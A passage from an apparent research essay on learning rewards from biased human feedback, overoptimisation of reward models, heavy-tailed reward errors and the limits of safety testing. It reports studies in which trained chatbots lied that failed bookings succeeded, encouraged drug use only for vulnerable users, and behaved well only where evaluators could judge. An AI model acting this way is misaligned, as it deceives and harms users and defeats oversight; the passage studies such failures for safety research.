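With unlimited comparisons, a learner can measure these log-odds exactly for every pair. If it also knows β, it can compute R + b for every answer, up to a shared constant. But it can't recover R alone, because adding any amount to an answer's true reward and subtracting the same amount from its bias leaves evaluators' choices unchanged.

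In the earlier medical example, evaluators see answer A, which lacks the warning, as 1 point better when it is actually 4 points worse, so they are biased in its favour by 5 points. They would choose A just as often if it were 1 point better and they had no bias, or if it were 10 points better and they were biased against it by 9.

Comparing groups of evaluators helps only partly, because it shows how much their biases differ but not which group is more biased. If pharmacists choose B 98% of the time and other readers choose A 73% of the time, the two groups' biases differ by about 5 points in log-odds. We would trust the pharmacists because of what we know about their training, which isn't in the comparison data.

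Changing β doesn't remove the bias either, because it only rescales R + b, but it does affect how much weight a learner gives to mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that when someone picks the worse option, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the medical example, a learner that knew the true rewards would assign the choice of A a probability of 12% at β = 0.5, but only 6 in a million at β = 3. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend using a low estimate of β when its value is uncertain.

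### The same behaviour with opposite rewards

The derivation above assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a more general argument. It describes a person as a reward combined with a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation can't tell which part of the behaviour comes from the reward and which from the planner.

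An operator who checks a machine before using it may dislike failures and choose well, or may want failures and always choose whatever is worst by their own standards. These two explanations predict the same actions in every situation, because reversing both the reward and the planner cancels out.

Preferring the simpler explanation isn't enough to identify the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Adding two minus signs to a program for the sensible explanation turns it into a program for the reversed one, so the two are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations, such as the idea that a person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, are close to the lowest possible complexity.

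Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would find sensible is more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. Their results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single symbol.

The same problem arises with explanations more plausible than that the operator wants failures. Suppose a failure happens 2% of the time, and the operator pays for a check only if it costs 5 or less. They may believe that a failure costs 1,000 and happens only 0.5% of the time. Or they may know the true rate but mind a failure only as much as a loss of 250. An AI system acting for the operator should pay for more checks than the operator does in the first case, but not in the second. If the operator always perceives a quarter of the true risk, watching them use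 other machines won't show which explanation is right.

An assumption about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, would settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They note that people often agree about what others want, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. For biased comparisons, one could assume a limit on the bias. If the bias in a comparison never exceeds 5 points, a perceived advantage of 6 points proves that an answer is better. In the medical example, the perceived advantage is only 1 point, so the true difference could be anywhere from −4 to 6.

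Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help recover their true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think his confidence means he has a strong hand. If we knew whether she had relied on the cards or on his behaviour, we could tell which explanation was right, provided we understood her reasoning correctly.

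### How accurate must the model of people be?

No model of human choice is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of comparisons. It measures the model's error by the KL divergence between people's actual choices and those the model predicts.

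A small error in a learner's model of human choices can be disastrous. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. When θ is near 0, low numbers are better, and the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that they hugely overrate numbers in a tiny interval around 1. A learner that sees a single choice of 1 infers that θ is near 1, the opposite of the truth. Narrowing the interval can make the model's overall error arbitrarily small.

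Hong and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any task with continuous actions, whatever data the learner has. But they consider it unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions the learner observes, and those actions aren't typical of the person.

Their positive result has two conditions. The data must identify a single true reward, and the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change, by at least an amount c. If both conditions hold, then

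average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average KL divergence covers only the states that the person visits. The original proof treats one term incorrectly, but a shorter argument gives the same bound when data is unlimited. At the true reward, the assumed model fits the data worse than a perfect model by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred reward can improve the fit by at most this amount, and the curvature then limits how far it can be from the true reward.

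The curvature condition roughly means that an action can't become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem that violates it, where moving up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

In their experiments, more accurate models of human behaviour led to more accurate inferred rewards. Simulated people moved around small grids with lava. Some were short-sighted, and others underestimated their 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the simulated pilots misjudged the physics or were still learning to fly. The researchers also trained a model to imitate 10 real players, who often crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. The learner had to infer only one number each time, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so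 the experiments don't show whether it could recover the severity of a rare disaster.

A bound on the error can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence when people misjudge where their actions lead. With the settings of their grid experiments, a total error of 0.01 in the probabilities of the next state gives a bound of 750. The bound also grows in proportion to the largest possible reward or loss, so it is looser for tasks that can end in catastrophe.

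The same difficulty affects comparisons. Suppose one answer is better than another by 10 points and β = 1, but evaluators click the wrong answer 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.044, yet the bound allows an error of up to 44 points, because the Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat at a difference that large (c is about 0.000045). The actual error is 5.4 points, since evaluators choose the better answer 99% of the time and the learner therefore infers a difference of 4.6. It would infer the same 4.6 if the true difference were 10,000, so a few careless clicks can hide how severe a harm is.

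In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate look for necessary and sufficient conditions under which each standard model of behaviour can tolerate errors. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines small changes in the observed behaviour and wrong model parameters.

When a learner infers reward from comparisons, the kind of error matters as well as its size. If one answer is better by 1 point, assuming β = 3 instead of 1 raises the predicted rate of choosing it from 73% to 95%, but the learner still ranks the answers correctly. A bias that moves the choice rate from 48% to 52% is a much smaller error, yet it reverses the ranking.

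### Learning the bias from data

A system could try to learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what can go wrong when a system assumes a bias. A student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that attributes this to a preference for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

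Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, then used it to infer those people's rewards from their behaviour. They needed extra assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. One was that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also either gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks or first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner.

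Each task was a grid in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. The researchers tested six kinds of planner, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, each with and without random noise. They measured what share of the maximum reward a system could earn by planning with the inferred rewards. They also tested an exact planning algorithm that assumed people were optimal.

| Simulated people | Exact planner, assumes optimality | Learned planner, most rewards known | Learned planner, no rewards known |
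|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 71.9% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 8.7% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

Without noise, the exact planner did better than both learned planners for all five kinds of biased people, even though its assumption was wrong. This was partly because the neural network planned imprecisely. Even when people were optimal, the learned planners earned only 87% to 89% of the maximum, compared with 98% for the exact planner. The task was also forgiving. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is, and a system can do well by going there and staying. Random noise removed the exact planner's advantage in most cases.

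Learning failed almost completely without known rewards or a near-optimal starting point. In one version, the network predicted an optimal person's moves in new grids 72% of the time, compared with 64% when it had the starting point. But planning with its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem, in which a learner predicts behaviour well and still gets the reward wrong.

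### Irrational behaviour as evidence

A bias can make the reward easier to identify if the learner knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random MDPs and measured how well a learner that knew the bias could identify the reward. With enough data, the learner did better with seven of the eight than with perfectly rational behaviour, at least at some strengths of the bias.

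Rational people with different goals sometimes do the same thing. In one grid world, a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks falling in to head for the larger reward, and so reveals which one it is. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so the learner could hardly narrow down four possible rewards. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which let the learner narrow the four rewards to about two.

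Optimism was the most informative bias in the random MDPs, which is encouraging because it resembles underrating the chance of a disaster. The exception was a version of prospect theory that takes the logarithm of each reward and weights losses differently from gains, which resembles the value distortion in the black-swan hypothesis. In this version, a loss of a million feels only twice as bad as a loss of a thousand, which probably makes rewards of different sizes harder to tell apart.

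The benefit depends on the learner knowing how people are biased. When the learner assumed that biased people made only random mistakes, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess about the reward. Knowing the type of bias, but not its exact strength, was often enough to do better than assuming random mistakes. However, Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, and they don't explain how to find out which bias a real person has.

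### What intervention adds to observation

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study whether an observer can tell that a person is biased. Their simulated user chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose an option succeeds 70% of the time, and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 85% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that if a user misperceives results at a fixed rate, no method based on choices alone can detect the bias better than chance. This matches the derivation for comparisons, where the learner observes only R + b. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, an observer who also saw the real results could gradually tell the biased user from the unbiased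 one.

Confirmation bias makes people more likely to dismiss contrary evidence the more firmly they hold a belief. Making an option fail several times in a row can help an observer detect this bias, because an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias sees the failures as successes and continues. In simulation, the observer could tell the two types apart in 16 rounds when it could also dictate the user's choices. When users chose freely, it took 27 rounds, but unbiased users suffered fewer forced failures.

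This doesn't work for every bias. If users misperceive only successes, forcing failures won't expose the bias, because users see failures correctly. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions can detect a fixed tendency to mistake failures for successes, the kind of error closest to the black-swan hypothesis. Their method also detects only whether a user is biased and doesn't recover the true reward. They didn't test it on human users, and they write that real systems should never fabricate outcomes.

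### Harms that people ignore or never encounter

If people give a disaster some weight and a learner knows how they distort its probability, the learner can work out the disaster's true cost. An operator who perceives a 2% risk as 0.5% and will pay at most 5 for a check must think a failure costs 5/0.005 = 1,000. But if the operator thinks failure is impossible and refuses to pay anything, even knowing that bias perfectly doesn't help, because the operator's behaviour contains no information about the size of the loss.

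Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't cover this case either. If the severity of a disaster has no effect on anything the learner observes, every possible severity fits the data equally well. The learner then can't single out the true reward from the data, and the curvature c is zero, so neither of the bound's conditions holds.

A reward model scores an answer that leads to an unseen disaster based on its similarity to answers that evaluators have judged. If evaluators reject dangerous doses of common medicines, the model may correctly give a low score to a dangerous dose of a rare one. But it may also carry over their mistakes, such as overlooking drug interactions. None of these results guarantees that the true reward or the bias follows the same pattern in cases nobody has judged.

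Developers can recover some of the information missing from biased feedback by describing a disaster to evaluators and asking them to compare it with other harms. Evaluators can then judge how bad the disaster would be, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Their answers don't show how likely it is, so developers need evidence about real outcomes to estimate that. Developers also can only ask about disasters they have thought of.

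## How can a small error in the reward become a rare, severe failure?

A reward model can score nearly every answer correctly, and training with it can still produce a dangerous system. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model gives it too high a score. Training therefore favours the answers with the most inflated scores as well as the good ones.

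Suppose the reward model's errors are independent of true quality, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. An answer that scores 3 points above average is, on average, 1.5 points better, and the other 1.5 points are error. If the errors have twice the spread of quality, the answer is only 0.6 points better. Optimisation is inefficient in both cases but does no harm, because true quality still rises with the score on average.

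Errors in the reward cause harm only if they get worse as answers move away from the ones evaluators judged. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means pursuing the learned reward so far that the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made an early measurement of it. Human judgements were too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

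They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence where it peaks under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the original model. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result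 may depend on their training settings.

The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the whole decline came from the estimation gap. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between evaluators' labels and what people really want, so in the terms of the black-swan hypothesis, they measured the decline with a perception gap of zero.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes overoptimisation as consistent across methods and model sizes. According to the survey, retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues'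 formula similarly predicts that if developers cover the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the gain grows only with the logarithm of k.

The return on more data is also small. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter judge to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on them. The best true reward that each reward model could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward models, the plain logarithm fitted about as well, but growth is very slow either way. In their theoretical model, if every judged answer is relevant to the prompt, increasing the data 500-fold from 600 comparisons raises the upper limit on the gain by only 37%. The judge was again a model, so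 these results don't include errors that people share.

### A large error on a rare answer

All these curves show averages, and an average can hide one very bad error. In the earlier example, a model writes a lethal answer once in a million attempts, and evaluators will probably never see it. Suppose the reward model scores that answer 10 points above every other answer, when its true reward is 1,000 points below.

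Over the answers that the original model writes, this error averages 1,010/1,000,000, or about 0.001 points. Testing the reward model on 10,000 new comparisons probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because there is a 98% chance that none of them includes the lethal answer. But training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(learned reward/λ), so the best policy under the learned reward writes the lethal answer much more often:

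| Penalty weight λ | How often the model writes the lethal answer | Average true loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1 in 6,700 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 in 46 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 998 in 1,000 | 998 |

The failure is rare and severe at λ = 2. At λ = 0.5, it happens often enough that developers would notice it at once. The intermediate settings are more worrying because a system that fails once in several thousand answers could easily reach the public.

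The error seems small at first because the average counts each answer according to how often the original model writes it. The trained model's results depend on how often the new policy writes it. If training makes no answer more than m times as likely, then

average error after training ≤ m × average error before training

In the last row, m is nearly a million, so an average error of 0.001 allows an error of about 1,000. A low error on the training data guarantees a good policy only if training doesn't greatly increase the probability of answers that are rare in the data.

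More comparisons of the same kind don't necessarily help. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail even though that reward converges to the true one as data accumulates. Zhu and colleagues proposed scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, which works if the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

A small KL divergence doesn't rule out such a failure either, because a change confined to 1% of answers hardly changes the distribution as a whole. Raising the probability of the lethal answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, and scaling down the probabilities of all other answers, gives a divergence of only 0.08. Choosing the better-scoring of two answers gives 0.19.

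### Heavy-tailed errors

In the lethal-answer example, a large enough penalty weight keeps the failure very rare because the reward model overstates the answer's advantage by a fixed amount. Some errors, however, can be arbitrarily large. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the threshold rises. For example, if the chance of an error above t is 1/t², one error in 10,000 exceeds 100 and one in a million exceeds 1,000.

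Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their proof constructs the policy. Take all outputs with a learned reward above some high threshold t, and let p be the original probability of producing one. Raise that probability to a larger number q, and scale down all other outputs slightly so that the probabilities still add up to one. The average learned reward rises by roughly q × t or more. The KL divergence is

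q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the true rewards are modest, so that the extreme learned rewards are almost entirely error. With a threshold of 1,000,000 and the 1/t² tail, p is one in a trillion. If the policy produces an output above the threshold once in a thousand attempts, then q = 0.001, and the average learned reward rises by at least about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The first term of the divergence is 0.001 × ln(1,000,000,000), or 0.0207, and the second is −0.0010, so the total is about 0.02. Even a penalty weight of 10,000 would subtract only about 200 from the gain of 1,000.

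Choosing a higher threshold makes the same gain even cheaper:

| Threshold t | Share of outputs moved above it | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | at least about 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | at least about 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | at least about 1,000 | 0.00003 |

To keep the gain at some level c, the policy has to move a share c/t of its outputs, which produces a divergence of about (c/t) × ln(1/p). With the 1/t² tail, ln(1/p) is 2 × ln t, which grows far more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, where p = e^(−t), ln(1/p) equals t, so the factors of t cancel and the divergence stays at about c however high the threshold.

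So when the error has a thin tail, a large increase in learned reward requires a large divergence. If the error is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to the divergence once the divergence is large. A divergence of 10 allows a gain of at most 12.6 points, and a divergence of 100 allows at most 105. The limit is tighter for a normally distributed error. An inequality in Aouad and colleagues' proof limits the gain to σ × √(2K), where σ is the standard deviation and K is the divergence. A divergence of 0.02 then allows a gain of at most a fifth of a standard deviation, and a gain of 1,000 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 500,000.

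The theorem describes the learned reward and doesn't determine how good or bad the extreme outputs really are. If they are useless but harmless, training leaves the system performing about as well as the original model. But if each one causes a true loss of 100,000, one output in every 1,000 is disastrous, while the rest are normal.

Kwa and colleagues also give a more hopeful result: if the error has a thin tail and is independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, as long as better answers always exist. Their printed proof assumes this conclusion in its last step, but a shorter argument works for tails as thin as the normal distribution's. The learned reward is the true reward plus the error, so e^(learned reward/λ) splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. Because the true reward and the error are independent, the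 error's factor doesn't change how often the policy gets each true reward.

Kwa and colleagues show that this result can easily fail when the reward model's errors are not independent of true quality. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with an average of zero, and that the reward model makes errors only on answers of middling quality. These errors have twice the spread of quality, but they are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all the extremely high scores come from middling answers with a large error in their favour, so selecting for higher and higher scores eventually brings quality back to average.

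### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a language model from Meta. The smaller model's scores on random text looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, because one plot contained an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

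Random samples give little information about extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for the text that Starling would score highest. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an ordinary score of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, yet would raise the average reward by only 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33), or 0.019. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a tiny divergence produces an enormous gain.

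The evidence for these two models is reassuring but limited. A sample of 30,000 can't show what happens at a probability of one in a trillion, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Larger and more recent reward models may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues also expect heavy tails when the rewarded quantity is itself heavy-tailed, as financial returns are.

Even with a heavy tail, training might not find the policy in the proof. Reinforcement learning reinforces only outputs that the system tries, and a system would almost never try one with a probability of one in a trillion unless earlier training had made it more likely. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that many other families of policies also score well.

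Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggest that real reward models have thin tails. Thin-tailed errors that are independent of true quality do no lasting damage, yet Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true quality. Overoptimisation can therefore happen without heavy tails, and a KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

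### Harm to a small group of users

A harmful act can also stay rare because the system commits it only against certain people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots on approval from users instead of paid evaluators. The users were simulated, mostly by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model the researchers trained. In each round, the chatbot talked to many users, and the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as approved and the worst-rated sixteenth as disapproved. They trained on these labels and repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

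At first, harmful behaviour could win approval from all users. When a booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also supported drug use, theft or violence when users wanted it to. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had safety training and almost never behaved this way in most settings.

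The researchers then made only some of the users vulnerable in the therapy setting. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent. Only the vulnerable users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a version with 10% vulnerable users, it urged a man struggling with methamphetamine addiction to take the drug to get through his shifts. When the notes described the same man as willing to examine his addiction, the chatbot advised him not to take it.

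Vulnerable users are not much safer when there are fewer of them, because the training objective adds up the results of separate conversations. The highest-scoring reply to a vulnerable user doesn't depend on how many other users there are. The KL penalty doesn't help either, because a smaller group reduces the reward for harmful replies and the penalty for them in the same proportion. A smaller group does provide fewer examples to learn from, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the harmful behavior weakening when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

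To target vulnerable users, the chatbot needs some way to tell them apart from others, but the cue can be arbitrary. In one test with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the notes differed only in whether they said the user preferred red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable group faster than when the notes called them gullible. In another test, the two groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

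When the chatbot can't distinguish users, the size of the vulnerable group matters. If a harmful reply gains as much reward from a vulnerable user as it loses from any other, it raises the average reward only when more than half of users are vulnerable. With 2% vulnerable, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. Personal information about users therefore makes this kind of failure more likely. Williams and colleagues point out that paid evaluators are less exposed to it, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

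Two safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour.

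The experiment shows that targeting can happen, but not how common it is. It involved no real users, and some conditions were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. The models were also small by current standards, though larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour when all users were vulnerable. The assumption that a few real users would reward harmful encouragement seems reasonable. It has some support from Wen and colleagues' study, in which real people approved more wrong answers after RLHF.

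### Two routes to a rare, severe failure

Evaluators' errors can lead to a severe failure in two ways. Evaluators may overrate a harmful act, so that training makes it more common, or they may give a rare harm no weight, so that nothing in the learned reward discourages it. Only the second way matches the S-black swan, whose rarity condition requires that people treat the event as impossible. The failure in Williams and colleagues' experiment happened in the first way, because vulnerable users saw the harmful encouragement and rewarded it. The persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study also arose in the first way.

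The machine from the earlier examples shows how the second route works. Running the check loses 15 points, and skipping it carries a 2% risk of losing 1,000. Suppose an untrained system skips the check once in a thousand runs, so the machine fails once in 50,000. Evaluators who think failure is impossible prefer skipping by 15 points. With λ = 1, the trained system then skips the check almost every time, and the machine fails about once in 50 runs. If the evaluators had weighed the risk correctly, they would have preferred checking by 5 points, and the machine would fail about once in 7 million runs.

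Training made failure a thousand times more common in this example, even though nobody rewarded failure, because the check that guarded against it had a downside and seemed pointless. If the check had had no downside, evaluators would have been indifferent to it, and the failure rate would have stayed at one in 50,000.

The two routes also differ in what keeps the failure rare. An overrated act can become almost certain, as the lethal answer does at λ = 0.5, unless only a few users or situations trigger it. A harm that evaluators ignore can't become more common than the hazard behind it, so the machine fails in at most 2% of runs, however hard developers optimise.

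Measuring the tails of learned rewards can't rule out the second route. If a disaster has a true reward of −1,000,000 and the reward model scores it at zero, the error is a million points, but the score looks ordinary. Kwa and colleagues mention that a learned reward can have thin tails even when the true reward and the error both have heavy ones. They consider this unusual, but we should expect it if people ignore extreme harms. Limiting rewards to a fixed range prevents runaway scores, but it can also keep the reward from reflecting how bad extreme harms are. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a stock-trading system trained this way would have no incentive to take account of huge losses.

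A KL penalty limits the damage from both routes. On the second, with λ = 10, the machine fails about once in 11,000 runs instead of once in 50. A stronger penalty brings the rate closer to the one in 50,000 from before training, but can't bring it any lower, because the learned reward still gives the system no reason to check.

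## Why might ordinary testing miss such a failure?

Tests can miss a rare, severe failure either because it never happens during testing, or because it happens and nobody recognises it as harmful. Developers can reduce the first problem by running more tests, or by estimating the chance of failures they haven't seen. The second problem is harder, because every count of failures depends on a person or a program judging which outcomes are failures.

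### How many tests are enough?

If a system fails with probability p in each test, the chance that n independent tests produce no failure is (1 − p)^n, the same expression that gave the waiting time for a black swan. Setting it to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean tests:

95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million tests without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) says that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

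If a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, one failure per million user-weeks means about 1,200 failures a week. If each test counts as one user-week, 1,000 clean tests are compatible with up to 3.6 million failures a week. Developers would need 3.6 billion clean tests to rule out a rate of even one failure a week.

The rule also requires that the tests be independent and resemble real use. Three million tests that reuse the same thousand scenarios provide little evidence about any other scenario.

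### When graders don't recognise the harm

A grader, either an evaluator or an AI model, labels each test result as acceptable or not. If graders recognise only a share s of the failures they see, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). With s at one in ten, three million clean tests exclude only rates above one in 100,000. If s is zero, every test looks clean and the results contain no information about the failure rate.

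The chance that a tester recognises a failure, s, is likely to be very low when testers share the misjudgement that shaped the model's training. Training can lower s further. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators rejected 59% of wrong answers before the model's task-specific training and 35% afterwards. If n tests found no failures, that drop in s would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from about 5/n to 8.6/n. The wrong answers were misreadings of a passage, so the figures for severe harms could be very different.

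Adding a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two graders each miss 1% of failures independently, both will miss the same failure once in 10,000, but if they always miss the same ones, both will miss one in 100. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) warn that monitoring models with similar training data may make similar mistakes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), reviewing lessons from industrial disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*, observe that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities together and then ignore the result.

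### When averages hide a small group

Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises satisfaction by 1 point on a 100-point scale for 98% of users and lowers it by 40 points for the other 2%. Average satisfaction rises by 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 points, so the new version looks better in a trial that reports only the average.

Separate results for the small group would reveal the drop, but testers have to know which group to look at. Even then, the results would miss the harm if the group likes what harms it. In the experiment with chatbots trained on simulated users' approval, the vulnerable 2% rated harmful encouragement highly, so their satisfaction would have gone up.

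The choice of measurement can hide harm to a group. Kroll and colleagues describe a health care model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients, using the cost of their past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measurement concealed it. Testing how well the model predicted costs wouldn't have revealed the problem, because these patients' costs really were lower.

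### When harm appears after the rating

Evaluators usually rate an answer before anyone acts on it. They can look for danger in the text, but their ratings won't reflect an overdose that the answer leads to a week later.

Harm can also build up over a conversation in which each reply looks acceptable. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. In a separate update, OpenAI describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These tests can reveal a harmful pattern in the replies, but not what happens to a real person afterwards.

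### When tests differ from real use

A system can pass every test and still fail in use because users give it problems that the tests didn't include. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, developers test a system on tasks easy enough for people to grade, then use it for ambitious work in biotechnology, where it proposes long sequences of amino acids that nobody can check by reading. If training taught the system to please evaluators, it may behave well only where evaluators can judge its work. Users together can also put far more effort than the testers did into finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

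Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that small, innocent changes to a question's wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

OpenAI has begun to replay real conversations to make its tests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with earlier models, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compared the results. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models.

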